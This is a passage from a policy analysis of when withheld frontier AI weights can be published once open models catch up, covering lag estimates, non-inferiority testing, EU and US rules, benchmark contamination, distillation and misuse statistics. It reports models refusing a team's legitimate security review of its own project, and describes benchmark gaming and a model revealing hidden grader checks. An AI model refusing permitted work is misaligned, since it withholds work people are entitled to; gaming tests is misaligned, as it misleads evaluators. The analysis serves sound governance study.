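A partial answer came in August with GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The assessment comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had predicted that this ability would spread. Barry's figure for the same model, a lag of six to seven months, is longer than the four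 months AISI found for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but the tests differ, so the comparison can't show that the gap has widened again.

The evidence supports a general lag of roughly three to five months, with no clear trend since 2023. The lag has shrunk in coding and probably in cyber abilities, at least through mid-2026. As with a fixed delay, a steady lag in months can still mean a growing difference in capability. A four-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as open models can on METR's trend since 2019, but 2.6 times as long on its trend since 2024.

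An open model can do harm even when it is far behind. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

A developer that withheld a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in early November 2026, could use these lags to estimate when an open equivalent will appear. A lag of two to seven months would put it between January and June 2027. That range is too wide to show when open models have actually caught up, so a catch-up trigger needs a test of each strong open model as it comes out.

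## Deciding that open models have caught up

Before testers can judge whether an open model has caught up, the developer has to decide which of the withheld model's abilities it must match, how closely, and under what conditions.

### Which abilities must match

Developers withhold models because of particular dangers, so a general index may not show whether open models have caught up in the relevant ways. In 2025 Anthropic said Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues note that by July DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was ahead of Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks. A catch-up rule based on those benchmarks would have let Anthropic release Opus 4's weights. But the benchmarks did not correspond to Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so they couldn't show whether R1 was as useful to a weapon maker.

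An index can also delay release for too long. If an open model matches the withheld one at writing exploits but is worse at law and medicine, its overall score will be lower, and the developer will keep the weights private after the reason for withholding them has gone.

The test should therefore cover the abilities that the developer named when it withheld the model, and define them narrowly. "Cyber" is too broad because, as Commey points out, one model can replace another for finding vulnerabilities but not for breaking into a network unaided. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked a suitably narrow question, whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

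If a developer withheld a model because of several dangerous abilities, open models should match it on all of them before its weights are released. Open models that match it only in hacking don't reduce the risk of publishing a model that is unusually good at biology. Different open models can match different abilities, since an attacker who wants exploits can download whichever model writes them best. The exception is an attack that needs two of the abilities within one long task, where switching between models might not work.

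### Testing both models as an attacker would use them

A model's safeguards can make it look weaker than it is. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a team that asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, through their makers' coding tools, for a security review of the team's own open-source project. Both refused, one by stopping early and the other by offering to pass the task to a less capable model.

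Suppose a withheld model can solve 80% of the test tasks but refuses one in eight, whatever their difficulty. It will score 70%. An open model that scores 68% without refusing anything then appears to be two points behind, when the real gap is twelve. To measure that gap, testers need versions of both models that don't refuse. They can train the open model further to make one, but only the developer can supply one for the withheld model.

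The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, contains a usable standard for this. Evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. They should also elicit the model's capabilities at least as skilfully as the relevant misusers could, including by fine-tuning it, adding tools and using more computing power per task.

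Equal elicitation is hard to arrange. By the time of the test, thousands of people may have spent months building tools and fine-tuned versions for the open model, while only the developer and a few testers have worked with the withheld one. Getting too little out of the withheld model is the more serious error, because it leads to an early release that nobody can reverse, while getting too little out of the open model delays the release. Where the effort can't be equal, more of it should go into the withheld model.

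The result also depends on which attacker developers have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers record a profile of the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The profile covers technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Two models that are equally useful to a funded team with a year to spare may differ greatly in how much they help one person with a laptop.

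Hardware accounts for much of that difference. Tencent's open model Hy4 Preview has 770 billion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison 2026, *Introducing Hy4 Preview*). Holding it in memory takes 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or fewer if it is compressed. If a withheld model had the same abilities but fitted on one chip, publishing it would give those abilities to many people who could not run Hy4. A catch-up rule should therefore count an open model as a match only if it runs on hardware no more expensive than the withheld model's and costs no more per completed task.

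### How close is close enough

Two models will almost never get identical scores, so the rule needs a margin, set at the largest shortfall that would make no practical difference to an attacker. Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is about as good as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the cheaper drug is worse by more than the margin unless the data rule that out.

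Suppose the withheld model solves 70% of 500 questions, an open model solves 68%, and the margin is 5 points. The observed difference is −2 points. If the two results vary independently, its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.68 × 0.32/500) = 0.029, or 2.9 points.

The one-sided 95% lower bound on the true difference is −2 − 1.645 × 2.9, or about −6.8 points. The test has not shown parity, because the open model could plausibly be almost 7 points worse. With 2,000 questions and the same scores, the standard error halves and the bound rises to −4.4 points, which is inside the margin.

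The last column of the table gives the chance that an open model would pass if both models' true success rate were 70%.

| Questions | Lower bound for scores of 70% and 68% | Parity shown? | Chance that an equal model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −9.6 points | No | 29% |
| 500 | −6.8 points | No | 53% |
| 1,000 | −5.4 points | No | 79% |
| 2,000 | −4.4 points | Yes | 96% |

"No significant difference" is a poor standard for parity because the result depends heavily on the number of questions. On a small test, a much weaker open model can meet it. Suppose the withheld model solves 35 of 50 questions and the open model solves 28. The 14-point gap isn't statistically significant with so few questions, so the open model would count as having caught up, even though the lower bound on the difference (open minus withheld) is about −30 points. On a very large test, the standard is too strict.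 With 10,000 questions, a 2-point gap is clearly significant, so the open model would fail despite being well within the margin.

The mistake is to treat a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence that there is none. A developer that wanted to publish could then justify it by testing less, whereas a non-inferiority test would give it a reason to test more. The choice of standard can move the date by months, as Epoch AI's two averages of four and six months showed.

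### Small tests, several dangers and repeated attempts

Few tests of dangerous abilities have as many as 2,000 questions. The UK AI Security Institute compared models on 70 short cyber tasks, and the test that Kimi K3 failed had 41 Chrome exploits.

Testers can measure the gap more precisely with a small test by comparing the models question by question, because both tend to fail on the same hard ones. Suppose that in the 500-question example the withheld model alone solves 8% of the questions and the open model alone solves 6%. The standard error is then √((0.14 − 0.02²)/500), or 1.7 points, and the lower bound is −4.7 points. The open model passes with 500 questions instead of the roughly 1,290 it would otherwise have needed.

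Even with this method, a test with 70 tasks is too small. If the two models disagreed on ten of them, the open model would have to solve at least two more tasks than the withheld one to show that it was no more than 5 points worse. The developer would have to pay for more tasks, accept a margin of about 8 points, or admit that the test is inconclusive.

Requiring a match on several dangers makes passing harder still. If the results were independent, an open model equal to the withheld one would pass tests on three dangers about 90% of the time with 2,000 questions per test, but only 15% of the time with 500. If a match on any one danger were enough, a model exactly 5 points behind on all three would pass about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test.

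Testing each new open model raises the chance of a false pass in the same way. If ten models in a row are each exactly 5 points behind, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck. Requiring a second pass on fresh questions cuts this to about 2.5%.

That second test is the best reason to require parity to hold for some time before releasing the weights. Open weights stay public, so a real match will last, but a finding of parity can turn out to be wrong. The European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of this kind, so a repeat takes about a month. Waiting two or three months would also show how people were misusing the open model, which is better evidence than any benchmark of what they might do with the withheld one. If the developer retrains its own model in the meantime, it should run the comparison again. Tse and colleagues recommend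 fresh tests after any material change in training, tools or the way a model is released.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU code

The EU code already contains a formal comparison between two models. A developer that shows its model to be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model can skip some duties, including independent evaluation before launch. The comparison is made for one risk at a time, and the model must meet three conditions:

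1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause that kind of harm.
2. On light benchmarks of both general and risk-specific ability, all its scores are equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that add no material risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, for instance in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

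Using this as a catch-up test would mean treating the withheld model as the new model and the open one as the reference. The result is stricter than the test above. The open model must keep up on general ability as well as on dangerous abilities, and the code also calls for a safety margin to cover measurement error. The code doesn't define how large a "negligible" margin is. With no tolerance, an open model in the 2,000-question example would have to outscore the withheld one by about 2.4 points before anyone could conclude that it was at least as good.

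The more important difference is that the reference model must itself be safe, so an open model doesn't qualify just by existing. It must have been on the market before the European Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. In either case, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to assess it fully. It would have the weights of a competitor's open model, but might not know enough about how the competitor trained it.

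The provision for a reference model that later loses its status works poorly for open weights. It gives the developer six months to find another reference model or to carry out the assessment it skipped. If that assessment goes badly, the developer can still restrict access to a hosted model, but it can't withdraw published weights, so the assessment would only identify risks that people are already exposed to.

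The same chapter uses a much looser comparison for security. Developers must protect a model's weights against theft unless its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption has no list of dangers, no margin and no requirement that the downloadable model be safe. That makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. It would be a poor rule for deciding when to publish weights, because publication also reaches people who would never have stolen them.

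### The US diffusion rule

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Officials would normally approve licences for companies based in certain allied countries and refuse them for companies based elsewhere.

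The bureau required no licence for open weights or for closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the control would have stopped applying to closed models as open ones overtook them. One stated aim was to give people time to understand each generation of models, and develop safety measures, before the most advanced weights spread around the world. Controlling a closed model can no longer provide that time once an equally powerful model is open.

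The rule has two weaknesses as a precedent for a catch-up trigger. First, it concerned the movement of closed weights between countries, so a company that needed a licence to store its weights in a foreign data centre could have published the same weights without one. Second, a threshold based on training operations is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of any particular danger, because two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in how well they write exploits.

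The diffusion rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, though nobody was enforcing it and people often describe it as rescinded. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the department withdrew a planned rule on AI chip exports in March 2026, the latest setback in its effort to replace the diffusion rule. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the department had not taken the steps needed for rescission.

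### When the matching model is itself dangerous

Finding that an open model has caught up with the withheld one doesn't show that either is safe. If the open model can help a beginner make a pathogen, the withheld one can too. Checking that nobody has found the open model dangerous wouldn't be enough either. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

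The reply, based on marginal risk, is that someone who wants to misuse the withheld model can already misuse its open equivalent, while the hospitals and researchers who would benefit from the withheld model still go without it. Tse and colleagues accept the core of this argument, that a release adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

The risk added by a release depends heavily on whether the existing open models are cheap and accessible. In Commey's model, a release adds *q*(1 − *a*) to what a group of attackers can be expected to do, where *q* is the ability the model provides and *a* is the chance that the group already has an adequate substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a matching open model needs a rack of expensive chips, so *a* is 0.9 for organised criminals and 0.1 for casual misusers. Publishing an equal model that runs on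 a home computer would then add 0.1*q* for the criminals and 0.9*q* for the casual misusers. The hardware condition suggested earlier would catch this case.

Other differences are harder to test for. A well-known developer's model may come with better software and clearer instructions, work in more languages, and have dozens of companies ready to host it. Each of these advantages can attract misusers who never used the first open model, even if the two models score the same on every test.

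Models with equal scores can also have different abilities. In the question-by-question example, the withheld model solved some questions that the open model could not, amounting to 8% of the total. Some of that is luck, which repeated attempts would reveal. But if the difference is real, an attacker with both models can do 76% of the tasks, up from 68% with the open model alone. A developer can check which dangerous tasks only its own model completes. If they include the step that has been stopping attackers, the equal overall scores don't matter.

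The marginal-risk reply also treats other developers' releases as fixed. If every cautious company followed a catch-up rule, the least cautious developer would in effect decide when all of them published. Each release would look harmless compared with the one before, but small increases in risk can compound.

A developer can limit this by letting parity permit publication but never require it. It can also keep a separate rule against releasing models that pose the worst dangers. Tse and colleagues' red-line rule is an example, with no stated exception for models that already have an open equivalent. Critics could fairly object that such a rule achieves little once the equivalent is public. Whether they are right depends on how many people would misuse the developer's model but can't or won't use the open equivalent. Commey lists a similar figure among the measurements that are missing.

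## How a catch-up rule can be gamed

A developer that wants to publish a withheld model gains if open models look better than they are, or if its own model looks worse. A developer that must publish but would rather stay closed has the opposite incentive. The rule can also go wrong without anyone gaming it, because companies that release open models want high scores for their own reasons, and one company's inflated score can trigger another's release.

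### Test questions in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" to mean that a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. "Benchmaxxing" means tuning a model to a test without the actual questions, for instance by training it on similar ones. Either can raise a model's score more than its underlying ability.

Some of the paper's evidence concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that Raschka put only 64 days behind at its release. It succeeded in 83.8% of attempts at 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a public coding test, but in 68.0% after small changes to the tasks' requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops can't be converted directly into extra days of lag, because the comparison covered only these two models and the changes may have made the tasks harder for closed models too.

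Other results are harder to explain innocently. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades its tasks with hidden checks. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges from the hidden checks. During ordinary attempts, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, and a capable model could guess some of the rules. But an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found that the model kept following such a rule even after they edited the task to contradict it.

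The clearest case is Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. After answering one test question, it wrote out the next ones and their answers, though they weren't in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, in this way. Its average over 20 tests was 85.2, the highest of four base models. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest. That adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway, but the other three models lost only 1.3 to 5.0 points.

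Leaked questions may affect rankings less than scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the results of 47 models on original and reworded questions from four tests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. This is probably because most of the models had been exposed to the tests to a similar extent.

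The 47 models date from the time of Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. All are open, so the study can't show whether open models gain more from leaks than closed ones. A catch-up rule may also depend on a few points between two models, so a stable ranking isn't enough. Xiao and Cheng put the 95th percentile of extra inflation at 3.5 points, close to the smallest effect they could detect, and the maximum at 16.4. With a 5-point margin, 3.5 extra points would let an open model count as caught up when it is really 8.5 points behind.

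Deliberate cheating takes little training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added three copies of six tests to a small training set. The model trained on it scored 10.8 points higher on average than one trained on a similar amount of clean data. On one mathematics test, it beat a model trained on 1.2 million clean examples, about 87 times as many.

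Comparing a model's results on original and reworded questions doesn't always expose contamination. Xiao and Cheng found that this comparison missed the problem in models that had trained on reworded questions, and only newly written questions revealed it. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits models through their answers alone, similarly warns that a clean result puts an upper limit on how much a model can have gained from memorising the exact wording, but is much weaker evidence against contamination in general.

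### Favourable tests and weak comparisons

A developer can also make a model look closer to the frontier by choosing which results to report. On the tests DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the frontier. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results, put the gap at eight months. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private PortBench, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 Interconnects post by Lambert, argues that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are, which helps them build a reputation.

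A single leaderboard can be enough for someone to declare parity. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Kimi K3's launch and relied heavily on Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena. The blogger Zvi objected in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind the best closed models at writing exploits.

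Even within one test, whether an open model has caught up can depend on the measure. K3 completed the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. K3 would satisfy a rule that only required an open model to be able to complete the attack, but not one that required a similar success rate.

The withheld model can also score lower than it should. Mozilla puts the best open model two points behind Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, but notes that Fable 5's score is for the deployed system, including "fallbacks" (requests that the host diverts to another model). Moonshot AI reports that Fable 5 also hit fallbacks in one of its comparisons. Zvi says Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort in its own tests. By contrast, UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off.

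A developer eager to publish could lower the withheld model's test scores by leaving its safeguards on, setting a low token limit, or testing an early version. Outsiders might not notice, because only the developer can run the model at full strength. The rule therefore needs to specify the exact version and the testing conditions in advance.

### Making sure that open models never catch up

A developer that would rather not publish the weights can avoid doing so indefinitely if it is allowed to replace the test whenever an open model does well on it. It will often have a good reason to replace the test, because a test can't separate the best models once they all score near the maximum. Zvi cites preliminary results in which K3 got nearly everything right on CyBench, a security test on which closed models had already done so. K3's score there therefore shows little about whether it matches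 the best closed models. A safer rule would let an independent tester choose the replacement before anyone has run the open model or the withheld one on it.

Adding domains has a similar effect. In the earlier example with 2,000 questions per test, an open model equal to the withheld one had about a 90% chance of passing on three dangers. That chance falls to about 70% with ten domains and about 50% with twenty. A developer could also pick a domain where open models are weak. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several facts in a very long text, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. That gap matters for legal work but has little to do with whether an open model can write exploits. The rule should allow new domains only for a danger the developer named when it withheld the model.

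The developer might also compare open models with a better model than the one it promised to open. Zvi compared K3 with the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which is a sensible way to judge how far ahead Anthropic was but would not work in a release rule. If open models stay four months behind the newest closed model, they will never match it, even though they will match each closed model about four months after its release.

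Finally, a developer could dismiss every strong open model as contaminated. Given the evidence on K3.1 Pro, the accusation would sometimes be fair. The rule needs to require testers to check both models for contamination, and to state how far a model's score may fall on altered questions before the original score no longer counts.

### Distillation

A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. In the original, technical sense, the student model learns to match the probabilities its teacher assigns to each possible output. Companies that host models don't usually share these probabilities, so competitors collect ordinary answers instead, and sometimes the written reasoning behind them.

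Under a catch-up rule, a developer that sells hosted access to a withheld model may help a competitor build the open model that triggers the withheld model's release.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had also got around OpenAI's restrictions.

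Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in presenting distillation as important. Lambert estimates in Interconnects that the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax came to 150–400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of training. Lambert concludes that this much data could meaningfully improve a model but probably wasn't crucial, and that DeepSeek's share was negligible.

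The dispute intensified with Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, on a large scale. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days since Fable 5 went public. Axios dates Fable 5 to June, so Moonshot may have had a few more weeks. The reply also doesn't address the older Claude models, which Anthropic says Moonshot had been using since at least February.

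Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, agrees that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3. Answers from a stronger model help most at the start of post-training, when they show the student model how to approach a new kind of problem. The student then goes through a long period of reinforcement learning, in which it has to generate its own attempts. As developers spend more on that stage, distillation explains less of the final result. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also considers distillation helpful but far from the main reason for Chinese companies' progress.

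Zvi thinks K3 probably did learn from Fable 5, but agrees that this is far from the whole explanation. K3 is also a very large model, and its unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If distillation from Fable 5 had given K3 an exceptional boost, its score would probably be above the trend. But the trend itself may include years of distillation, so the score doesn't show how open models would do without any.

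The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's poor results on cyber tests as support for the accusations. K3 may have done poorly because Fable 5 refuses many cyber requests, so a competitor can't collect its answers to them. But the results could equally mean that K3 is worse at difficult reasoning. If the first explanation is right, hosted access helps open models catch up in general ability faster than in the dangerous abilities that the host blocks. A catch-up rule based on a general index would then trigger the release of the withheld model's weights before open models matched it in those dangerous abilities.

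Nobody has measured how many months distillation cuts from the lag. The evidence suggests that it speeds up some competitors but doesn't determine whether they catch up. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off distillation would only temporarily set back the companies that rely on it.

A developer can still use distillation to trigger the release early. It could police accounts loosely, making it easier for others to distil the withheld model, or distil the model itself. According to Nolan, Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling its own withheld model. Under a carelessly written rule, a developer could publish a distilled copy of its model and then cite it as proof that open models had caught up.

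A rule can easily exclude the developer's own open models. Excluding every competitor's model that was distilled from the withheld one would be much harder, because the evidence is mostly in the host's private records. That exclusion would also give a developer that wanted to stay closed a permanent excuse. An open model's origin makes no difference to its users, so if a distilled model writes exploits as well as the withheld one, attackers already have that ability.

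### The ratchet

A catch-up rule can raise the level of open models even if every test is conducted honestly. Suppose a developer may publish a withheld model when the best open model scores no more than 5 points below it. The published model then becomes the best open model, and the next release can score up to 5 points higher than that. The table starts with the best open model at 60.

| Release | Best open model beforehand | Newly opened model | Gap under the rule | Rise since the start |
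|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 65 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Third | 70 | 75 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 75 | 80 | 5 | 20 |

Each release passes, but together they raise the open level by 20 points. In general, *n* releases with a margin of *m* can raise it by *n* × *m*. The releases can come from four companies that haven't coordinated. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem "biocreep". Each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, so an approved drug may eventually be much worse than the original.

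A proper non-inferiority test slows the ratchet but doesn't stop it. With 2,000 questions and a 5-point margin, a release passes only if the measured gap is below about 2.6 points, so four releases near that limit would add up to about 10 points. A gain of the same size also matters more near the top of the scale. Going from 60% to 65% raises a model's odds of success by about a quarter, while going from 90% to 95% more than doubles them.

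One remedy is to keep the reference model fixed. If every release has to be within 5 points of the original 60, only the first one passes. But the limit then stays the same even when open models genuinely improve. If an unrelated company publishes a model that scores 80, a withheld model with the same score still can't be released.

Another option is to exclude models that developers opened under the same rule and use the best remaining open model as the reference. In the example, the second release isn't allowed because the reference is still 60. If an unrelated open model reaches 68, developers may publish models that score up to 73. The exclusion has to cover fine-tuned versions of the opened models as well, or someone could make a small improvement to one and present it as independent. It can't reliably cover distilled versions. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil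 from than closed ones, so each release could also help unrelated developers raise the reference.

A cap on total movement removes the need to trace where a model came from. For example, a newly opened model might have to score no more than 10 points above the best open model of a year earlier. If the four releases all happened within a year, the third would fail, because its score of 75 is more than 10 points above the earlier best of 60. But the cap also blocks harmless releases when unrelated open models have improved quickly.

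All three remedies sometimes require disregarding a model that anyone can download. By the fourth release, attackers already have a model that scores 75, so the marginal risk comes only from the last 5 points. The remedies therefore make sense only if the aim is to limit how fast the total risk grows, not just the risk that each release adds.

### Private tests

Private questions are the best protection against contamination and tuning, but they don't stay private forever. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a test whose creator had kept the questions, answers and source documents off the public web until publication. It warns that a test nobody has seen at first may be partly contaminated a few months later. This may have happened to DeepSWE. When it was new, GPT-5.5 scored 70% and Kimi K2.6 scored 24%, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up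 the AI coding leaderboard*. Kimi K3.1 Pro later scored 83.8%, but its score fell by almost 16 points when researchers altered the tasks.

A withheld model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can read the test questions. A developer that wanted to publish early could leak them and wait for them to turn up in the next open model's training data. Testers can keep questions from an open model's developer by running the model on hardware that the developer doesn't control, as CAISI did when it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud-based chips. For a withheld model, testers should use new questions for each comparison or run the model on hardware that its developer can't monitor.

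They can also give both models original and altered versions of the same public tasks. Suppose the withheld model scores 85% on the original DeepSWE tasks and 80% on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be only about 1 point behind on the originals, but 12 points behind on the altered tasks. If the withheld model instead scored about 69% on the altered tasks, K3.1 Pro would still be about 1 point behind, and the alterations would just have made the tasks harder for both models.

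## Opening after a clean record in hosted use

Under a clean-record trigger, the developer offers hosted access to the withheld model, watches for serious misuse and failures, and opens the weights if it finds none over a stated amount of use. A typical rule might require 180 days of general access without a serious incident. By contrast, a fixed period, a successor or a catch-up test can trigger a release without anyone looking at what people do with the model.

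The case for the rule is that large numbers of users try things that testers never think of. In a comment to the US government on open weights, OpenAI (2024) said that even extensive testing can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the closest precedent. OpenAI announced the model, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cited concern about people generating "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It published the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019), 264 days after the announcement.

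OpenAI didn't offer the public hosted access to GPT-2, so it had no logs of what people did with the model. Solaiman and colleagues instead monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found discussions of misuse, which they attributed to publicity around the launch, and a few explicit plans to misuse the model. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. The researchers found no direct misuse on public forums, but said they could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminal groups, which are much harder to observe.

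Four outside partners studied the model as well:

- Cornell University asked people how credible they found its text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one.
- The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each.
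- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning.

The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more inclined to publish, but Middlebury had shown that misuse was possible. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, although OpenAI had said in August that a practical detector would probably need 99.9% or more. When OpenAI published the full weights, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

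By then, outsiders had also made withholding much less useful. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Before the full release, *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students with no experience in language modelling had replicated the largest version with about $50,000 worth of computing. The students published their weights. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, worked on another replication, described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. Other developers had released even larger models since August. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

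GPT-2 is only a loose precedent for a clean-record trigger. OpenAI never specified how long a quiet period had to last or what would count as an incident. In August it planned to publish the full model within a few months but said malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this, so its plan was closer to a schedule with a rule for stopping. The record also came from smaller models whose weights were already public. People could alter those models freely, which made the record more relevant to an open release, but OpenAI couldn't see most of what they did.

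### What a quiet period proves

Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) during a boom in keyhole surgery, when some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications. They reminded readers that if an event has not happened in *n* independent cases, and *n* is more than 30, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*.

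The rule follows from the chance of a clean record, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if each of *n* cases has a probability *p* of going wrong. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If *p* were any higher, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance.

Suppose each day of hosted use counts as one case. After 180 days with no recorded incidents, the upper bound is 3/180 incidents a day, or about 6 a year, assuming the developer notices every incident. If it notices only a fraction *d* of them, the bound after *n* such days rises to 3/(*nd*) a day. A developer that notices one incident in five can therefore record none for 180 days while up to about 30 a year take place.

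| Quiet period | Bound if the developer catches every incident | If it catches half | If it catches one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 6 a year | 12 a year | 30 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year | 6 a year | 15 a year |
| 3 years | 1 a year | 2 a year | 5 a year |

Counting requests instead of days gives the same result. A host that serves a billion requests a day would have 180 billion requests without an incident after 180 days. The bound per request would be tiny, but at 365 billion requests a year it would still allow 6 incidents. If people used the model ten times as much after publication, with the same risk per request, it would allow 60.

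The cases also aren't really independent, because once someone publishes a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), thousands of people can copy it. Quiet months before a jailbreak is published are therefore weak evidence of what will happen afterwards.

The developer also has to know its detection rate. It could have testers pose as misusers and count how many its monitoring team catches. If the team catches 4 out of 20, the best estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 7%. The upper bound after 180 days without a detected incident would then be about 85 incidents a year instead of 30. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining two pessimistic estimates, as this bound does, makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level.

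*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends being "candid" instead of conservative, by starting from everything already known about the risk and updating it with the clean record. Suppose a developer thinks its model will cause either no serious incidents or an average of two a year. If the developer starts with a 10% chance of the worse case and would detect every incident, 180 days without a detected incident reduce that chance to 4%. If it starts at 50%, the chance falls to 27%, or only to 45% if the developer detects one incident in five.

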